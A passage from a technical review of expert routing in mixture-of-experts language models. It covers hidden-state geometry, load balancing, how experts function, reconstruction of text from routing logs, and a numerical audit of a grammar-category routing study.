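Here $\Pi$ projects a vector onto the main directions of the hidden states in a sample, and $\|W_r \Pi\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector within those directions. The proof splits the difference $x_i - x_j$ into a part inside the main directions and a part outside them, then applies the triangle inequality. If the outside part is negligible, tokens that are close in the main directions must get similar scores. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the outside part was close to zero once $\Pi$ kept 1,200 of the 2,048 directions.

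Similar scores usually select the same experts, but when scores are nearly tied, a small change can alter the selection. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) state in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the selected set stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the $k$th and the next highest score. In the four-expert example from the first section, the second and third highest scores are 1.0 and 0.5, so changes of less than 0.25 in each score cannot alter the selection.

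Such ties matter in practice. Wang and colleagues removed the minor directions from hidden states in one layer of several models and compared the router's ranking of experts before and after. The top-ranked expert rarely changed, but when 1,200 of 2,048 directions were kept, the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The selected set probably changed less often, because a swap between the fifth and sixth experts would also count as a change. An expert that mostly enters the set in sixth or eighth place may be selected because of details of the hidden state that the bound treats as negligible.

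Wang and colleagues tested the bound by comparing all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Tokens with close hidden states always had close scores. They then averaged the hidden states in each of 200 texts, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics, and compared the texts. In all five models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, texts with more similar averages used more similar experts. A web text and a mathematics text typically had less similar hidden states than two texts from the same collection, which would explain why histograms differ between domains.

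The hidden state also represents different things at different depths. When Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and a sentence about coding, gpt-oss-20b selected mostly the same experts for it in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. This is one word in one model, but it fits the idea that early hidden states mostly reflect the token and later ones mix in more of its context.

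### Similar routing does not need similar hidden states

Wang and colleagues call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage in their abstract, but their plots support only the claim that it is sufficient. Two tokens with very different hidden states could have similar or very different scores, and in some models the same was true of whole texts. They also acknowledge in their introduction that tokens with different hidden states can activate similar experts.

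A routing choice depends on only some directions of the hidden state. Adding the same number to every expert's score changes neither the softmax nor the top-k choice, so only differences between scores matter. With $N$ experts, at most $N-1$ of these differences are independent. OLMoE's router therefore responds to 63 independent directions in a 2,048-dimensional hidden state. Two hidden states can differ by any amount in the other 1,985 and still get the same experts with the same gate weights. Labzin and colleagues confirmed in four models that the directions the router responds to are enough to reproduce every selected set of experts.

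Measuring similarity only in the directions that affect the router's scores would make the word "necessary" accurate. But it would also make the claim almost true by definition, because the claim would then mean only that tokens get similar scores when they are similar in the respects that determine their scores.

The directions that the router ignores matter to claims about specialization in two ways. First, tokens that differ in most respects can share an expert. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that in a late layer of both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, the 20 features that best predicted an expert's selection fell into about 11 groups of meaning on average. Second, the selected expert receives the whole hidden state, including the directions that had no effect on its selection, so an expert with a flat routing histogram can still process nouns and verbs differently.

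### What load balancing removes

Wang and colleagues also argue that load balancing makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. They write each hidden state as $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the $\xi_i$ average out to zero. When the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear:

$$p_e \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{s_e - \bar{s}}{N}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the token's average score over all experts. Averaging over the batch cancels the contributions of the $\xi_i$ and leaves only that of $\mu$. The average probabilities are then equal only if $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score, and such a constant has no effect on routing.

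The derivation uses a simplified loss and assumes that the router has no other objective, so in real training the shared part should lose influence rather than disappear. Wang and colleagues saw roughly this in gpt-oss-20b. Hidden states within a text became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores did not, and the router gave little weight to the shared direction. They found no suppression of that direction in Trinity-Mini, whose developers used a balancing method without an extra loss. However, Trinity-Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, and its developers also used a different optimizer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

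If every text in a batch is code, whatever marks a token as code is part of $\mu$, and balancing pushes the router to ignore it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Qiu and colleagues found flat domain histograms when they computed the balancing loss on small slices of a batch. Wang and colleagues did not train models to test this. If it is right, domains can be easy to read from a model's hidden states even when its routing hardly separates them.

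### Three cases that resist interpretation

Wang and colleagues present three exceptions to the rule suggested by the account so far, that texts about similar things should have similar hidden states and so use similar experts.

They first took solutions by 60 language models to 30 problems from a mathematics contest and ran the texts through three mixture-of-experts models. For each text, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing in a layer. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one. The sets for solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than those for solutions to different problems by the same model. The overlap was far higher for repeated solutions to one problem by one model.

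The figure of 60% means little on its own. If usage were perfectly even, each set would contain 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67%. Comparing the overlaps is more informative, and shows that changing who wrote a solution alters routing about as much as changing the problem. Wang and colleagues varied the problem, the writer and the random seed only one at a time. They did not compare different problems by different writers, so it is unclear how much overlap comes from the shared problem. All the texts were contest mathematics, so the result is not evidence against some experts being used more for mathematics in general.

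In the second case, Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, pairs of requests that differed in one respect: two concepts to explain in the same style, one concept to explain in plain or mathematical language, or contest problems to solve in different languages. Expert usage over the prompts was nearly identical within every pair. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and which would happen could not be predicted from the prompts.

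Averaging may explain part of this. Two requests that share most of their words will have similar routing totals over the prompt, even if the few words that differ are routed quite differently. The reply then contains hundreds of tokens in another style or language. The examples are few, but they show that findings from prompts cannot be assumed to hold for generated text.

In the third case, Wang and colleagues found that two unrelated texts, a question from a difficult academic benchmark and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon, used almost the same experts in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b. To test whether the other experts mattered, they counted expert usage on a single handwritten paragraph, kept the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last layers, and disabled the rest. With up to two layers restricted this way, the loss on prompts about four topics rose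 by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when they added a completion to the prompt, whether the completion came from gpt-oss-20b or another model.

They suspect the cause is the fixed format in which gpt-oss-20b starts its answers. If every answer opens with the same few tokens, late layers that are preparing that opening may hold similar hidden states whatever the prompt is about. Removing the standard formatting around the prompt reduced the effect, and an instruction-following version of ERNIE-4.5 that does not produce reasoning did not show it to a comparable degree. Whatever the cause, an analyst who had logged only prompts could have mistaken 20 necessary experts per layer for unnecessary ones.

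### Whether the experts compute different things

Wang and colleagues conclude that specialization is a property of the representation space, not of the routing architecture. This is well supported as an account of which experts the router selects, but it would be equally true if every expert were a copy of one network, like the identical pair in the first section.

Experts with different weights can produce the same output for a particular hidden state. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that the layer's output is then the same whichever of them runs, if their gate weights are equal. Finding out whether this is common requires looking at the experts themselves.

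In *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, Liu (2026) computed each expert's Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output number changes with each input number. Liu averaged it over many inputs and compared experts by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical up to scale. The average similarity was between 0.03 and 0.09 in three layers of Mixtral and almost exactly 0 in Qwen1.5-MoE, although the hidden states the experts received partly overlapped. This is good evidence that the experts are not copies of one another, but weaker evidence of a useful division of labour, because two large matrices of unrelated random numbers would also have a similarity close to 0.

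Experts can receive similar inputs without being redundant. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) summarized each expert by the main directions of the hidden states routed to it. In six models, the directions of two experts differed about as much as those of nearby groups of tokens within one expert. But in all 18 layers they examined, the selected experts' directions accounted for a token's hidden state better than those of other experts with similar loads. They then kept the routes fixed and added the lower-ranked selected experts back one at a time in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. Next-token prediction improved in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

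According to *Beyond Routing* (2026), a study of image models, the features an expert amplifies in its inputs need not match those used for routing. Every expert in these models distinguished animate from inanimate things, so an expert that received mostly one kind of image was not the only one able to recognize that kind.

### How training ties routers to experts

There is nevertheless a reason to expect some connection between an expert's inputs and its function. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) start from the gradients that update the weights during training. The router's score for expert $i$ is the dot product of its row $r_i$ with the hidden state $x$. Inside the expert, each row $u_k$ of the input weights also forms a dot product with $x$. By the chain rule, both gradients are multiples of the hidden state:

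$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \gamma_i \, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = \delta_k \, x$$

An expert gets no update from a token it does not process. Over training, the router's row for an expert and the expert's input weights therefore both accumulate updates from the hidden states routed to that expert. If so, explaining routing by the geometry of the hidden states is compatible with specialization, because each expert's weights adapt to the region of hidden states it receives.

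The argument does not guarantee a close match. The multipliers $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_k$ differ and can have opposite signs, so two sums over the same hidden states can point in different directions. Ahrac and colleagues note that AdamW, the usual optimizer, also rescales each coordinate of the updates separately. In a model like OLMoE, which applies the softmax to all the experts before selecting the top k, the router's rows for unselected experts also receive some update.

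They therefore measured the match in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the titles of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. Among selected experts, those with higher router scores tended to have stronger initial responses to the token in all three models. The difference between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. Each expert multiplies the hidden state by two input matrices, the gate and up projections (unrelated to gate weights). The table gives the average difference in response size, in standard deviations, and the number of layers in which selected experts responded more strongly.

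| Model | Gate projection | Layers | Up projection | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

An expert's stronger response to the router's direction may not be useful, so Ahrac and colleagues also tested the effect of removing that direction in OLMoE. One layer at a time, they removed the component along the router's row for each selected expert from that expert's input, leaving the router's choices and gate weights unchanged. As controls, they removed components along 32 other directions derived from the expert's own weights. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control. In the remaining layer, the loss fell slightly. So the experts do use the information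 that led to their selection, but they also use other information, since removing the router's direction did the most damage of the 33 in only one layer.

Ahrac and colleagues think that the standard load-balancing loss breaks this coupling, because it updates every expert's row on every token. They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one balanced with the loss and the other with biases. The average cosine similarity between the router's rows was about 0.6 with the loss and between 0.13 and 0.32 without it. But a component that all the rows share adds the same amount to every score, as in Wang and colleagues' result on load balancing, so it cannot affect routing. Subtracting the average row before comparing would show whether the parts that distinguish the experts had also become more alike. The model with the loss also had a penalty on large router scores, so the two runs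 differed in more than balancing.

In a further experiment, they replaced the learned router with a simple rule. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it had received, and each token went to the experts whose averages it most resembled, with biases to keep the load even. Perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of balancing. At least in this small model, routing hidden states by their similarity to earlier ones works nearly as well as learned routing. The rule did worst on rare tokens, which suggests that learned routers make some finer distinctions.

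This evidence suggests that an expert that often receives certain hidden states has probably adapted to them in training. It does not show that those hidden states correspond to a category such as verbs, or that the expert's computation on them is specific to that category.

### Recovering the text from its routing

Each layer's router reads a different hidden state, so the full routing record can contain far more information than any one layer's choice. In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (2026), Nuriyev and Kulp measured how much by trying to reconstruct text from the record. They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, in 32-token pieces, and saved only which 4 of the 32 experts ran in each of the 24 layers. They then trained networks to predict the tokens from these records and tested them on other text.

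A small network given the routing record of a single token predicted the exact token 63.1% of the time, from a vocabulary of about 201,000. A larger network given the records of all 32 tokens predicted 91.2% of them correctly. Some of the improvement presumably comes from regularities of language, since a reader who has recovered most of a sentence can guess the rest.

The counts show why this is possible. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, which allows at most 10.5 nats per layer and 252 nats over 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp's estimates of each layer's actual entropy add up to 143 nats. That total is an upper limit on the information in the record, because choices in different layers partly repeat one another. Identifying one item in the vocabulary takes at most 12.2 nats, far less than that limit.

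These results strengthen the objection that Antoine and colleagues' part-of-speech classifier might simply recognize words from their routes. With the full record, a classifier could use this method to predict almost any category that depends on the word. Suppose someone splits the vocabulary at random into two equally common groups, "red" and "blue". A classifier that recognized words from their routes would be right for the 63.1% of tokens it identifies and for about half of the others, which gives an accuracy of roughly 82% on an arbitrary category. Antoine and colleagues tested other models and more than two categories, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with this figure. But a random grouping of words into categories of the same sizes would be a useful control for any such result.

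Nuriyev and Kulp tested one model on short texts, using routing records from every layer. They did not measure how well text can be reconstructed from only a few layers, or how well the method transfers to another model. Because they are concerned about privacy, they recommend handling routing records as carefully as the text itself. This also applies to researchers who publish routing logs of private conversations with the text removed.

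## A worked audit: grammar categories in an English–German model

Gopinath and colleagues trained their English–German model to find out whether a router treats stored word knowledge differently from grammatical rules. They conclude that routing in such a model "develops measurable category-dependent organization". They published enough controls and intermediate results for a reader to check much of this with a calculator.

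### The design

The question comes from Michael Ullman's theory of human memory, which Divjak, Milin and colleagues (2022) summarize in *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*. In this theory, declarative memory (knowing that) stores words and irregular forms, while procedural memory (knowing how) handles syntax and regular inflection. Gopinath and colleagues use the theory only to choose their categories and do not claim that routers work like human memory.

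Each test sentence has one marked word from one of three categories:

- Lexical words are irregular forms, such as the past tense "became" and irregular plurals. In German, the category also covers determiners marked for gender.
- Grammatical words are regular past-tense verbs and auxiliaries that agree in number with their subject.
- Syntactic words are subordinating conjunctions, such as German "weil" ("because").

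The model has eight layers. Layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 each have eight experts and a router that selects three of them per token. The paper gives the total size as 86.4 million parameters, but eight experts of the stated width in each routed layer would bring the total to about 145 million. The table of token vectors takes up 61.2 million parameters, and attention plus a single feed-forward network of the stated width in each of the eight layers accounts for the other 25.2 million. Either each expert has an eighth of the stated width, or the count includes only one expert per routed layer.

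Gopinath and colleagues trained this design on two schedules, each with 16 epochs of 300,000 sentences. The gradual schedule is English only for eight epochs, then adds German, starting at 20% and rising to 50% by the end. The mixture schedule is 80% English and 20% German throughout. The two schedules have similar shares of German overall (18.4% and 20%) but very different shares at the end of training. A difference between the resulting models could therefore come from the last few epochs rather than from learning English first.

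OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the 12,000 test sentences, 2,000 for each category in each language, and a parser checked them. Every sentence has an ungrammatical twin in which the marked word is altered or missing. The reported accuracy (29.0% with the gradual schedule and 29.7% with the mixture) measures next-token prediction on the correct sentences. Gopinath and colleagues did not report whether either model prefers a correct sentence to its twin, so the study cannot link routing to grammatical ability.

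For each marked word, they saved the soft routing distribution in all four routed layers. They averaged the distributions within each category and computed the mutual information (MI) between expert and category.

### How large the association is

The table gives the MI in nats for all the test sentences and for each language separately.

| Layer | Gradual, all | Gradual, English | Gradual, German | Mixture, all | Mixture, English | Mixture, German |
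|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.381 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.103 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.646 | 0.112 |
| 7 | 0.021 | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.074 | 0.114 | 0.065 |

With three equally common categories, the maximum is $\ln 3 = 1.099$ nats, so the layer-5 values of 0.115 and 0.260 are 10% and 24% of the maximum. In layer 7 of the gradual model, the association is less than 2% of the maximum. The mixture model's English value in layer 5 is the largest, at 59%.

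Shuffling the labels in the gradual model gave an average MI of 0.0003 in layer 5, so sampling error among independent sentences cannot explain the MI of 0.115. All these values are calculated from soft probabilities, which include the five experts that did not run. The paper gives no MI for the experts the router selected.

Gopinath and colleagues say the association is strongest in the middle layers and collapses in the last one. Layer 5 has the highest overall MI in both models, but layer 3, also in the middle, has less than layer 1. In the mixture model, the last layer has slightly more than layer 3. In the gradual model, MI for German falls from 0.144 in layer 5 to almost nothing in layer 7. MI for English also falls, from 0.103 to 0.057, but stays above its values in layers 1 and 3. Gopinath and colleagues say both patterns recurred in a second pair of training runs, but they give values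 from those runs only for layer 5.

### What the controls add

The controls all use the gradual schedule, and the values are for layer 5.

| Run | MI, all | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (3 experts per token) | 0.115 | 0.103 | 0.144 |
| Random expert selection | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Router frozen at its starting weights | 0.027 | 0.065 | 0.014 |
| 2 experts per token | 0.110 | 0.177 | 0.135 |
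| 4 experts per token | 0.238 | 0.411 | 0.114 |
| Half the load-balancing strength | 0.148 | 0.329 | 0.104 |

The frozen router reaches about a quarter of the main model's MI, and Gopinath and colleagues caution against crediting the whole effect to what the router learned.

The random control's unrounded MI is 0.0018, three times the average for 12,000 independent random choices (0.0006). A value that high should occur in only about one sample in 10,000. A smaller test sample or random choices shared by several tokens would explain it. The discrepancy is far too small to matter next to 0.115, but it suggests that the control run differed from the main one in some unreported way.

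Selecting four experts per token instead of three doubled the MI, which Gopinath and colleagues did not expect, but this result comes from a single run. Retraining the mixture model with a new random seed changed its MI from 0.260 to 0.113, a larger change than the one from selecting a fourth expert. The doubling could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

The effect of weaker load balancing is smaller, but it has independent support. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models with 32 experts on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. They calculated the share of each expert's tokens that came from its most common language, counting only tokens that clearly belonged to one language. When they weakened the balancing, this share rose and the load became less even. Gopinath and colleagues also found that the load was less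 even when balancing was weaker. Falke and colleagues tested languages rather than grammatical categories, so their experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

Load balancing pushes the router to use experts independently of category only when nearly all the tokens in a balancing batch belong to one category, as with the code that Qiu and colleagues studied. Gopinath and colleagues' statement, in setting up their significance test, that load balancing "explicitly pushes the router toward category-independent expert usage" is therefore too broad. A sentence contains words of several grammatical classes, so this pressure hardly arises for grammar. It could arise for language, because every batch in the first eight epochs of the gradual schedule was English.

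### How many words the categories contain

Nearly every marked word belongs to only one category, so the mutual information could reflect particular words rather than the categories themselves. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many different words each category contains.

The earlier counts of 21 English conjunctions and 17 auxiliaries come from a table on the diversity of the test material, which also lists 46 irregular verbs and 30 irregular plurals. The paper calls these "tokens" without defining the term, but numbers this small make sense only as counts of distinct marked words.

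The table cannot describe exactly the 12,000-sentence test set behind the MI values, because it covers 3,000 English conjunction sentences and the test set has only 2,000 English syntactic sentences. It may describe a larger pool from which Gopinath and colleagues drew the test set. If so, the test set has at most 21 different English conjunctions. The prompts also suggest a small vocabulary, since the German example is a request to GPT-5.1 for ten sentences, with a list of eight preferred conjunctions.

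The published numbers allow a rough estimate of what shuffling labels among word types, instead of sentences, would give for English. For three equally common categories with $n_c$ equally common words each, the bias formula for MI becomes

$$\frac{N-1}{9} \sum_c \frac{1}{n_c}$$

The diversity table leaves out regular verbs, so this estimate assumes that there are 46 of them, the same as the number of irregular verbs, and that each half of a category supplies half of its sentences. Under these assumptions, the lexical category carries as much information as 73 equally common words, the grammatical category as much as 50, and the syntactic category as much as 21. If each word always goes to a single expert, assigned without regard to category, the chance MI with eight experts is 0.063 nats.

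If each of the 12,000 sentences had sent its marked word to a single expert, the sentence shuffle would have averaged 0.0006. The reported average of 0.0003 implies that the soft distributions in layer 5 vary about half as much. This lowers the estimate for a word-type shuffle to about 0.03, and lowers it further if some of the variation is between occurrences of the same word.

The English MI in layer 5 is 0.103 for the gradual model, about three times this estimate. For the mixture model it is 0.646, ten times even the one-expert figure. Both associations might therefore remain significant under a word-type shuffle, the second by a wide margin. The same calculation gives chance values of about 0.04 and 0.03 in layers 1 and 3 of the gradual model, where the English MI is only 0.051 and 0.037. The p-values of 0.000999 in those layers may therefore reflect little more than which words happened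 to go to which experts.

This does not replace the word-type shuffle, which anyone with the routing logs could run in minutes. If GPT-5.1 used "because" in half of the conjunction sentences, the chance values would be considerably higher.

### What else the categories differ in

An association that survived a word-type shuffle could still have causes other than the distinction between stored forms and rules. The syntactic words are all conjunctions, while the lexical words are mostly verbs and nouns. A router that separated parts of speech, as Antoine and colleagues report for larger models, would produce a high MI here even if it did not respond to that distinction.

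The surrounding text differs too, because GPT-5.1 received a separate prompt for each kind of word. For example, the prompt for irregular verbs specifies a main verb without an auxiliary, and the prompt for conjunctions specifies a clear subordinate clause. The marked word's hidden state reflects everything before it in the sentence, so these differences could also affect routing.

Gopinath and colleagues checked frequency by comparing irregular with regular English words in three frequency bands. In layer 5, the MI was as follows.

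| Frequency band | Gradual | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Medium | 0.021 | 0.098 |
| Rare | 0.226 | 0.249 |

Gopinath and colleagues correctly infer that the most frequent words alone cannot explain the effect. But the table also shows that routing hardly separates irregular from regular forms among frequent words. If the two kinds are equally common in that band, the maximum MI is 0.693 nats, and the gradual model's 0.015 is about 2% of it. The high values for rare words are hard to judge without knowing how many different words that band contains, because a handful of words could produce a high MI by chance. They tried to build a stricter, frequency-matched comparison but left it out because the word frequencies were too skewed.

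The check on how word pieces are combined is also uncertain. According to the limitations section, the results were stable across different methods, but the full check was not repeated on the final routing logs. Most marked words are a single piece, so the choice of method probably has little effect.

### Distances that do not match the MI

Gopinath and colleagues also report a Jensen–Shannon distance for each pair of categories in the gradual model.

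| Pair | Distance | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical and lexical | 0.079 | 0.0062 |
| Grammatical and syntactic | 0.115 | 0.0132 |
| Lexical and syntactic | 0.122 | 0.0148 |

The squared distances add up to 0.0342, so the four-ninths rule for three equal categories gives an MI of about 0.015 nats. The reported MI is higher than this in every layer, and more than seven times as high in layer 5. Either one set of numbers contains an error, or the distances and MI values come from different routing tables or use different units.

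The paper does not say which layer the distances describe. A possible explanation, which is only an inference, is that Gopinath and colleagues averaged the routing over all four layers by expert number. Experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, so their preferences would largely cancel out. Averaging over four layers divides each layer's deviation from overall usage by 4 and its square by 16. If the layers' preferences are unrelated, the MI of the averaged table should be about one sixteenth of the sum over layers:

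$$\frac{0.0520 + 0.0384 + 0.1148 + 0.0207}{16} = 0.014$$

This is close to the 0.015 implied by the distances.

Mixed units could also be responsible. The paper uses a natural logarithm for entropy but an unspecified "log" for MI. If the MI values were in bits and the distances in nats, the distances would imply an MI of 0.022 bits for layer 7, close to the reported 0.021. The layer-5 MI would then be 7% of its maximum, not 10%.

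The question matters most for claims about particular experts. According to the paper, grammatical words are routed more often to experts 1 and 3, and syntactic words to experts 3 to 5. The figure behind this claim also doesn't specify a layer. If it shows an average over layers, "expert 3" is not an actual network in the model, so nobody could mask it to test the claim.

The order of the distances also differs from what Ullman's theory would suggest. The theory assigns regular inflection and syntax to the same memory system, so the grammatical and syntactic categories should be closest. The closest pair is instead grammatical and lexical, both of which include past-tense verbs. Part of speech explains this order more simply, although the order means little if the distances mix unrelated experts. The division between grammar and vocabulary is not clear-cut in people. Divjak and colleagues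 had Polish speakers judge sentences with and without a second task that occupied their memory, and found a graded difference between the two.

### Language and the second seed

To check that routing by category was not just routing by language, Gopinath and colleagues computed the MI conditional on language. In layer 5, it was 0.124 for the gradual model and 0.379 for the mixture model. Both values are correct but add no new evidence, since each is the average of the English and German values in the table of MI by layer, with the two languages contributing equally. The balanced test set had already ruled out language as the source of the association.

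The difference between the conditional and pooled values is more informative. In layer 5 of the mixture model it is 0.119 nats, so an expert's mix of categories depends on the language. In the gradual model it is only 0.009, which would happen either if the model sent each category to the same experts in both languages or if it used separate experts for each language. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing is most similar across languages in middle layers, which favours shared experts, but they studied much larger models.

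The paper's main claim about training is that the gradual schedule keeps the association balanced between the languages, whereas the mixture concentrates it in one of them. The evidence is the gap between English and German MI in layer 5. With the first seed, the gap was 0.042 under the gradual schedule and 0.534 under the mixture. With the second, it was 0.084 and 0.135. The language with the higher MI changed between seeds under both schedules.

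The second pair of results differ less when expressed as ratios. One language's MI was 2.3 times the other's with the gradual schedule and 2.7 times with the mixture. The contrast between schedules also does not hold in every layer. With the first seed, the difference between the languages was almost the same under both schedules in layer 3 (about 0.055) and layer 7 (about 0.05).

The control runs are further evidence against the claim. The gradual schedule left a difference of 0.296 between the languages with four experts per token, and 0.225 with weaker balancing. Both are larger than the mixture's 0.135 with the second seed. If the gradual schedule reduces the dominance of one language, the effect seems to depend on other training settings.

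Gopinath and colleagues also report higher overall MI with the mixture under both seeds. In layer 5, the values were 0.260 and 0.113 with the mixture, and 0.115 and 0.089 with the gradual schedule. The lower mixture value is slightly below the higher gradual value, so changing the seed can matter as much as changing the schedule.

### Which claims the data support

The data support the claim that the soft routing of the marked words differs by category in these trained models. In layer 5, the difference is far larger than random selection produces and several times larger than with a frozen router. The difference is modest in the gradual model and much stronger for English in one of the two mixture models. It also occurs without a gradual schedule, so it does not require learning the languages in sequence.

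The evidence is weaker for a preference that extends across the words of a category. The estimate for English makes this plausible in layer 5, but confirming it would require a word-type shuffle. A gradual schedule may balance the languages, but a fair test would require further training runs in which both schedules have the same mix of languages in the final epochs.

The data do not show that the router separates stored forms from rules, because the categories also differ in part of speech, vocabulary and surrounding text. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge most of this problem. They write that the study does not fully separate the effect of category from those of token identity, frequency, morphological complexity and part of speech, and they ask readers not to treat the results as evidence that each category has its own isolated mechanism.

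This study does not support any claim about what an individual expert does for grammar. Gopinath and colleagues identify preferred experts by number but not by layer, and they measure nothing downstream of the router's probabilities. They did not mask any experts, which they say limits their causal claims, and they propose masking and routing interventions as the next step.

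## Choosing between single experts, groups and paths

The measures described so far treat a single expert in a single layer as the unit that might be associated with a category. Four recent studies question or refine that assumption. They propose a small group of experts that is used for every subject, experts that each handle several unrelated topics, experts that each have one narrow task, and sequences of experts across layers. All four studied OLMoE, along with other models, so their findings should be comparable.

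### A group that serves every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026, a different team from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick) asked whether the same experts handle all subjects. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. They sorted the subjects into nine domains, such as physics, humanities and law, and recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question. They kept only the domains whose routing formed a distinct cluster, then built a "standing committee" of experts for each layer.

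1. Average each expert's weight over the questions in a domain, and rank the experts.
2. Keep the experts that rank in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains. With nine domains, that means at least eight.
3. Compute the mean and the variance of each remaining expert's rank across domains.
4. Drop an expert if another one ranks at least as high on average and is at least as stable, and is strictly better on one of the two.

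The committees have between one and five members. The domains also share many experts that are not on a committee. In OLMoE, two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts, whereas two random sets of eight would share one on average.

According to the paper's abstract, the committee consistently captures the majority of the routing. But it takes more than half of the weight in only 10 of 26 layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of 48 in Qwen3 and none of the 16 in OLMoE.

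Committees are small partly because of step 4. In OLMoE's first layer, expert 49 ranked first in all nine domains, so no other expert could match its average rank. That layer's committee therefore has only one member, regardless of how many experts the domains share.

A committee of four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the largest share, 70.5%. That model runs six routed experts per token, so four experts that always ran with equal weights would take 67%. Qwen3's largest committee has five members and takes 67.0%, while five of eight equally weighted experts would take 62.5%. Shares are this close to the equal-weight figures in most layers, which suggests that the weights cover only each domain's top $k$ experts, although the paper defines them on the full soft distribution. If so, the main finding is that the same experts ran in every domain, not that the router concentrated its weight on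 a few of them.

That finding may apply only to the last token. In this analysis, one OLMoE committee of three experts receives 44% of the routing. If three experts received that share across all tokens, the load would be far out of balance, and OLMoE's developers trained it to balance load. A multiple-choice prompt usually ends with the same few words whatever the subject, so the router may receive similar hidden states there. Repeating the analysis on every token of the questions would show whether the finding holds beyond the last token.

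Routing could still differ between domains even if the same committee held for all tokens. Suppose three experts take 44% of the routing in both mathematics and law, and the other 56% goes to entirely different experts in each. If the two subjects are equally common, the MI between subject and expert is $0.56 \times 0.693 = 0.388$ nats, more than half of its maximum. Committee members' shares can also differ by subject, since an expert with 30% of the mathematics routing and 10% of the law routing can rank near the top in both.

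Wang, Xu and colleagues think the committee handles reasoning and syntax while other experts supply subject knowledge. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms did not consistently go to particular experts. But they counted a word only if it activated an expert in at least three domains, a requirement few chemistry terms could meet. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* gives some independent support from a different model, in which the few experts that processed "bank" in both its river and finance senses mostly handled determiners and other function words.

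A committee's membership also depends on $k$. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure for OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained with $k = 6$ instead of 8, and 17% remained with $k = 4$.

### One expert, several unrelated topics

Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. *RouterInterp* argues that the topics at one expert are mostly unrelated, and calls this superposed specialization. One reason it gives is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Another is that load balancing over small batches pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts, as Qiu and colleagues found.

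An invented example shows how this affects routing statistics. A layer has three experts and runs one of them for each token. The text covers nine equally common topics from three subjects.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | injuries | vaccines | diets |
| Electronics | diodes | batteries | antennas |
| Law | patents | wills | contracts |

The topic determines the expert exactly, and the MI between them is $\ln 3 = 1.099$ nats, the most that three experts allow. But every expert receives a third of each subject, so the MI between subject and expert is 0, and each subject's routing has the highest possible entropy. An analyst with only the three subject labels would wrongly conclude that routing ignores content.

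If the router had instead given each subject its own expert, the topic MI would also be 1.099. So the topic MI shows that topics are routed consistently, and the subject MI shows whether related topics go to the same expert. Neither can show that there is a reason injuries and diodes are grouped together, since randomly assigning three topics to each expert would give the same topic MI. Fine categories also need much more data. With 1,000 topics and 64 experts, it takes about 3 million independent observations to bring the bias in MI below 0.01 nats.

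*RouterInterp* uses a sparse autoencoder because researchers don't have a list of the topics a router responds to. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Many features correspond to something a person can name. The study picked the 20 features that contributed most to selecting each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters.

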